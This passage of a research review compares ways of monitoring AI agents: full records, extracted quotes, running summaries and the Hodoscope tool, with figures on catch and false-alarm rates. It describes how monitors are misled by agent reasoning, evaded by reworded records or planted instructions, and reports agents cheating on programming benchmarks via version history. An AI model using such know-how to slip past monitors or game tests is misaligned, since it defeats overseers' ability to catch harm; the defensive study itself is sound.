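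A monitor's catch rate is the share of harmful records it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless records it flags. Both are needed to judge a monitor, since one that flagged everything would have a catch rate of 100%. Most monitors give each record a suspicion score, so a developer can catch more harm by lowering the threshold for flagging and accepting more false alarms. A fair comparison between summaries and full records therefore has to hold the false alarm rate roughly constant.

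### Harmful tasks on a computer

For *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 52 harmful tasks that an agent could carry out by typing commands, such as turning off a firewall or deleting system logs. They tested nine models as the agent, giving each the system password and up to 15 steps per task, and used a program to check whether it had succeeded. GPT-5 completed 42% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90%.

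Four other models, or other copies of the same ones, acted as monitors. A task counted as detected if the monitor flagged it as malicious at any step. In one version of the test, the monitor read the user's instruction and the agent's written reasoning and commands; in the other, it read only the commands. The table gives the average detection rate across the nine agents.

| Monitor | Commands, reasoning and instruction | Commands only |
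|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 69% |

The missing reasoning may explain only a small part of the average drop of 12 percentage points. The second column leaves out tasks that the agent refused immediately, because there were no commands to judge. For GPT-5, that left 23 of the 52 tasks. Two Gemini models and Mistral Large 2 almost never refused, so their two columns cover nearly the same tasks, and their average drop was only about 2.5 points. A refusal usually explains what is wrong with a request, which may have made the refused tasks easy to detect.

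Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When an agent had to overheat a processor until the computer shut down, a monitor that read the agent's reasoning treated the task as a legitimate stress test. When the monitor saw only the commands, it flagged the task.

Tian and colleagues then tried hierarchical summarization on one agent, Claude Sonnet 4. The monitors' catch rate rose by up to 13% above the level they had reached with the agent's reasoning. On 52 tasks, a 13% gain means five more detections if the increase is relative, or seven if it is in percentage points. With so few tasks, some of the gain could be luck.

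The gain was larger with Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is plausible because a monitor that summarizes has to notice which commands matter, describe their effects correctly and later combine the descriptions. A weaker model is likely to do worse at each step, which would offset part of the benefit of seeing the whole task at once. But Tian and colleagues compared only two monitors on one agent, and they did not test this explanation.

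A more serious problem is that every task was harmful, so the test can't measure how often the monitors raise false alarms. Summaries may have helped the monitors recognize harm, or just made them more suspicious of everything. The ranking of the monitors is ambiguous for the same reason. GPT-4o, one of the oldest, caught the most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than both of its successors. These older models may have been better monitors or just quicker to call anything malicious.

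### Judging quotes instead of the full record

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured false alarms in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 records of agents at work, divided into two groups. In the first, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent (a decomposition attack). In the second, the agent encounters a prompt injection, and the record counts as harmless if the agent ignores the injection. An open model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, wrote most of the text, including the simulated results of the agents' actions.

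One of the monitors scores the agent using quotes from the transcript rather than the full transcript. After each message from the agent, one model call picks out at least five word-for-word quotes relevant to whether the agent is behaving suspiciously. A second call gives a score based only on those quotes and the user's first message. Pramod and colleagues adapted this method from Arike and colleagues, who had found that monitors often do better when they are given less information.

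The table shows catch rates with a false alarm rate of at most 10%, for monitors based on Gemma and on Qwen3.6 27B.

| What the monitor judged | Decomposition, Gemma | Decomposition, Qwen | Injection, Gemma | Injection, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 80.7% | 81.5% | 80.1% |
| The agent's latest action, given the full record so far | 94.3% | 94.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
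| Quotes from the record so far | 93.2% | 85.9% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| The overall intent of the full record so far | 95.6% | 95.9% | Too many false alarms | Too many false alarms |

With Gemma, monitors did about as well reading quotes as reading the full record, but with Qwen, their detection rate for decomposition attacks was 9 points lower when they read quotes. Monitors did better with either quotes or the full record than with the latest message alone, so earlier context helped.

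Performance depended more on the question the monitor had to answer than on how much it read. Monitors that rated the overall intent of the record failed on prompt injection because they reacted to malicious instructions in the harmless records too, even though the agent had ignored those instructions.

The records were short, so the test was not hard for the full-record monitors. A decomposition record had around 30 messages, and Gemma wrote about 1,400 tokens for each record in the main set. The quotes could be up to 900 tokens long, so they were not necessarily much shorter than the record. The test is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's much longer interactions, where distraction is a bigger concern.

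Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the first flag was timely, meaning it came after the agent had committed to something harmful but no later than the action that achieved the goal. At message 25 of one record, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email, and at message 68 it sends stolen data to the attacker, so a first flag between those messages counts as timely.

On decomposition attacks, the quote method with Gemma flagged 49.5% of harmful records in time, compared with 43.3% for the monitor that judged the latest action using the full record. With Qwen, the quote method flagged 48.4% in time and the full-record monitor 51.4%. Most of the remaining flags came too early, but these weren't all mistakes. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent message.

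These results use thresholds chosen on the test data. When the researchers set the thresholds beforehand, using 58 harmless records, the quote method with Qwen caught only 54% of decomposition attacks because its threshold was too strict, with a false alarm rate of 1.3%. A developer would face the same difficulty in choosing a threshold before knowing how the monitor will behave.

Extracting quotes can also make good behavior look bad. If an agent refuses a request because it looks like fraud, the extractor may quote the agent's remark about fraud, and the second call then receives that remark without its context. With Gemma, the quote method gave such refusals an average suspicion score of 5.1 out of 10, although it flagged few of them. The monitor that judged the latest action with the full record gave them an average of 1.0.

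False alarms were worse when the reader summarized in its own words. In a related design, one model read the untrusted text and passed a summary to a second model, which gave the verdict. The second model gave the highest possible score to about a quarter of the harmless decomposition records, so no threshold could keep false alarms below 10%. Pramod and colleagues traced most of this to the summary, which had biased the second model toward a verdict of harmful. The test by Tian and colleagues could not have revealed this problem because it included no harmless tasks.

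Quotes have another advantage over a free summary, which is that a simple program can check whether each one really appears in the record.

### What the extra reading costs

Extracting quotes did not reduce the compute that monitoring takes, although a summary should. After each of the agent's messages, the extractor reads everything so far, just as the full-record monitor does. It can then write up to 900 tokens. The second call can write up to 400, and the researchers ran it five times to average the scores. Each check can therefore produce up to 2,900 tokens, compared with 1,000 for the full-record monitor.

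Rereading is the larger expense on long records. If a monitor rereads everything after each of N equally long messages, it reads

N(N + 1)/2

message-lengths in total. For 30 messages this is 465, and for 300 it is 45,150, or about 150 times the length of the record. A method saves money only if it stores the results of its earlier reading instead of starting over each time.

Having the monitor reason for longer wasn't worth the extra tokens either. When Qwen reasoned step by step before scoring, it wrote 38 to 113 times as many tokens across four kinds of prompt and became slightly worse at separating harmful records from harmless ones. Gemma became slightly better, but wrote 49 to 80 times as many tokens in the cases where the researchers had a count.

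### Summarizing the history but not the current action

Keeping a running history avoids the rereading. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) used one to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Their benchmark has 2,264 actions by agents that control a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. People labeled 1,000 of them as off-task because the agent was following a planted instruction, causing harm by accident, or doing something unrelated to the request.

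After each action, a model compares the screenshots taken before and after it and writes a short description of what happened. When the agent proposes its next action, a second model judges it using these descriptions, the user's request, the proposed action and the current screenshot. The descriptions cover only past actions, so the second model sees the proposed action directly.

The best version of this system caught 77% of the off-task actions, and its reported precision implies a false alarm rate of about 7%. Task Shield, which compares actions with the user's goal, caught 74% with the same underlying model, but its false alarm rate was about 37%.

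Ning and colleagues compared three kinds of history on a quarter of the benchmark. A bare list of the agent's actions gave the worst results. Adding the old screenshots helped, but replacing them with short descriptions worked best. A description averaged 41 tokens and a screenshot more than 1,000, so a history of 50 steps would take about 2,000 tokens instead of more than 50,000. Each check took 11 seconds with descriptions and 18 with screenshots.

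This is the best evidence so far that a summary can be more useful than the original. The summary helps here because the raw record consists of pictures and clicks at screen coordinates, which current models often have trouble interpreting. "Opened the settings menu" is easier to use than a pair of coordinates and two nearly identical pictures. Summarizing helps less when the log is already in plain words.

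The summarizer could also be much cheaper than the judge. When Ning and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-5.1 to write the descriptions, the catch rate fell only from 75.1% to 74.3%, and false alarms also fell slightly. Using the smaller model for the judge's final analysis lowered the catch rate to 65.7% and raised the false alarm rate from about 10% to 15%.

The type of summary may explain why this seems to conflict with the larger gain for the stronger monitor in the test by Tian and colleagues. Condensing a whole task into a report requires deciding what is important, which is much closer to the monitor's job than describing one click at a time without having to decide whether anything harmful is going on.

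### Finding behavior that nobody thought to look for

A monitor can miss cheating even in a complete record if it hasn't been told what to look for. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 a command that a programming agent had used to look up the correct solution in a project's version history. The model described the command as a routine part of investigating the problem. Once the researchers explained the trick, the model immediately identified it as cheating.

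Their tool, Hodoscope, uses very short summaries to help people find such tricks:

1. A model describes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent reason. It leaves out the names of files and projects.
2. A program places the descriptions on a map, with similar ones close together.
3. The program compares groups of records, such as those from different models. For each point on the map, it takes the density of one group's actions and subtracts the average density of the other groups'.
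4. A person looks first at actions from areas where this difference is large, and can open the original text of each one.

Leaving out names matters because two agents may do the same thing in different projects. In the raw text, their actions might look unrelated.

To measure the benefit, the researchers counted how many actions a person would have to inspect, in the suggested order, to reach the first confirmed case of cheating. They repeated this ten times on random halves of the data.

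| Set of programming tasks | With two-line descriptions | With the raw text | In random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |

The descriptions made a clear difference only on SWE-bench, where sorting by the raw text was no better than a random order. On the other two sets, the difference was small compared with the variation between repetitions. The tool worked about as well with a weaker summarizer and a different program for comparing the descriptions. One run at the default settings cost about $35 for 11,855 actions averaging 11,000 characters each.

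Hodoscope also found previously unknown cheating in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents have to rewrite code that the designers removed. The original code was still in the version history. After the maintainers fixed this, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

The method depends on differences between groups, so it has trouble detecting misbehavior that all the groups share or that happens only once. It could easily miss the school agent copying bank details. With the names removed, the description might be "Copied a file to another folder", which would also fit thousands of harmless copies.

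This loss of detail is tolerable because the descriptions only determine what a person reads first, and the person then reads the original. The descriptions alone would be a poor basis for a verdict. The second line is also a guess about the agent's motives, which a monitor without access to the action might treat as fact.

### How omissions and inventions add up

None of these four studies compared summaries with the originals to count what was missing or made up. In the comparison by Anthropic's safeguards team described earlier, 98% of summaries were complete enough to judge harm, but that figure covers only the first stage of summarizing.

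Even a low omission rate can become a problem when a model summarizes summaries. Suppose each stage keeps a crucial detail with probability r, there are k stages, and the monitor catches the harm with probability c if the detail reaches it. If it never catches the harm without that detail, the overall catch rate is

rᵏ × c

The table gives rᵏ, the chance that the detail survives, for three assumed values of r.

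| Chance that one stage keeps the detail | After 1 stage | After 2 stages | After 3 stages | After 5 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |

A model could summarize the school agent's log every day, then combine the daily summaries into weekly ones and the weekly ones into a monthly report. If each of these three stages keeps the sentence about the outside folder 95% of the time, the sentence reaches the monthly report 86% of the time. A monitor that recognizes the problem in 90% of the reports that mention it would then catch the problem 77% of the time overall. If the same monitor could also catch it 77% of the time by reading the full log, the summaries would not improve detection, although they might still save money.

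The calculation assumes that each stage's omissions are independent. If the summarizer classifies copying files as routine, it may leave out every instance, and then more days of evidence won't help.

The risk of relying on an invented detail also grows with the number of summaries a report uses. If a model invents an incriminating detail in one of every 1,000 summaries, a report that draws on 300 summaries has a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of using at least one that contains an invention. As with Anthropic's reviews, reading the interactions that a report cites exposes inventions more easily than omissions.

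### Text that tries to influence its summarizer

Text can mislead a summarizer, just as it can mislead the rewriters that clean up web pages for agents, and a monitor given only the summary would have little chance of detecting the error.

Hodoscope's summarizer is instructed to ignore any instructions in the material it summarizes and to report failed actions as failures. Zhong and colleagues did not test how much protection either instruction gives.

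Ning and colleagues put their safeguard in the judge, which checks the current screenshot for planted instructions before it assesses the action. The judge caught 90% of actions that followed such instructions, compared with 68% of actions that were merely irrelevant. In live tests on 50 tasks with planted instructions, the whole system cut the attack success rate from 32–60%, depending on the agent, to 2–6%. The judge still missed some well-disguised instructions. The summarizer's prompt had no warning about planted instructions, even though later checks rely on the summarizer's descriptions.

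Pramod and colleagues tested whether rewording could hide harm from monitors that read the full record. A model reworded text in records that a monitor had already flagged, without changing the harmful actions. In each test, at most 5 of 40 records escaped detection after the rewording. At its normal threshold, the monitor that judged the agent's latest action missed none of the 40 injection records and one of the 40 decomposition records. The researchers did not test rewording against the quote method. A live attacker could also change the actions as well as the wording.

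These results favor summaries that record what an agent did over summaries that retell its explanation. The monitor that mistook the overheated processor for a stress test saw the relevant commands, but it also saw the agent's explanation of them.
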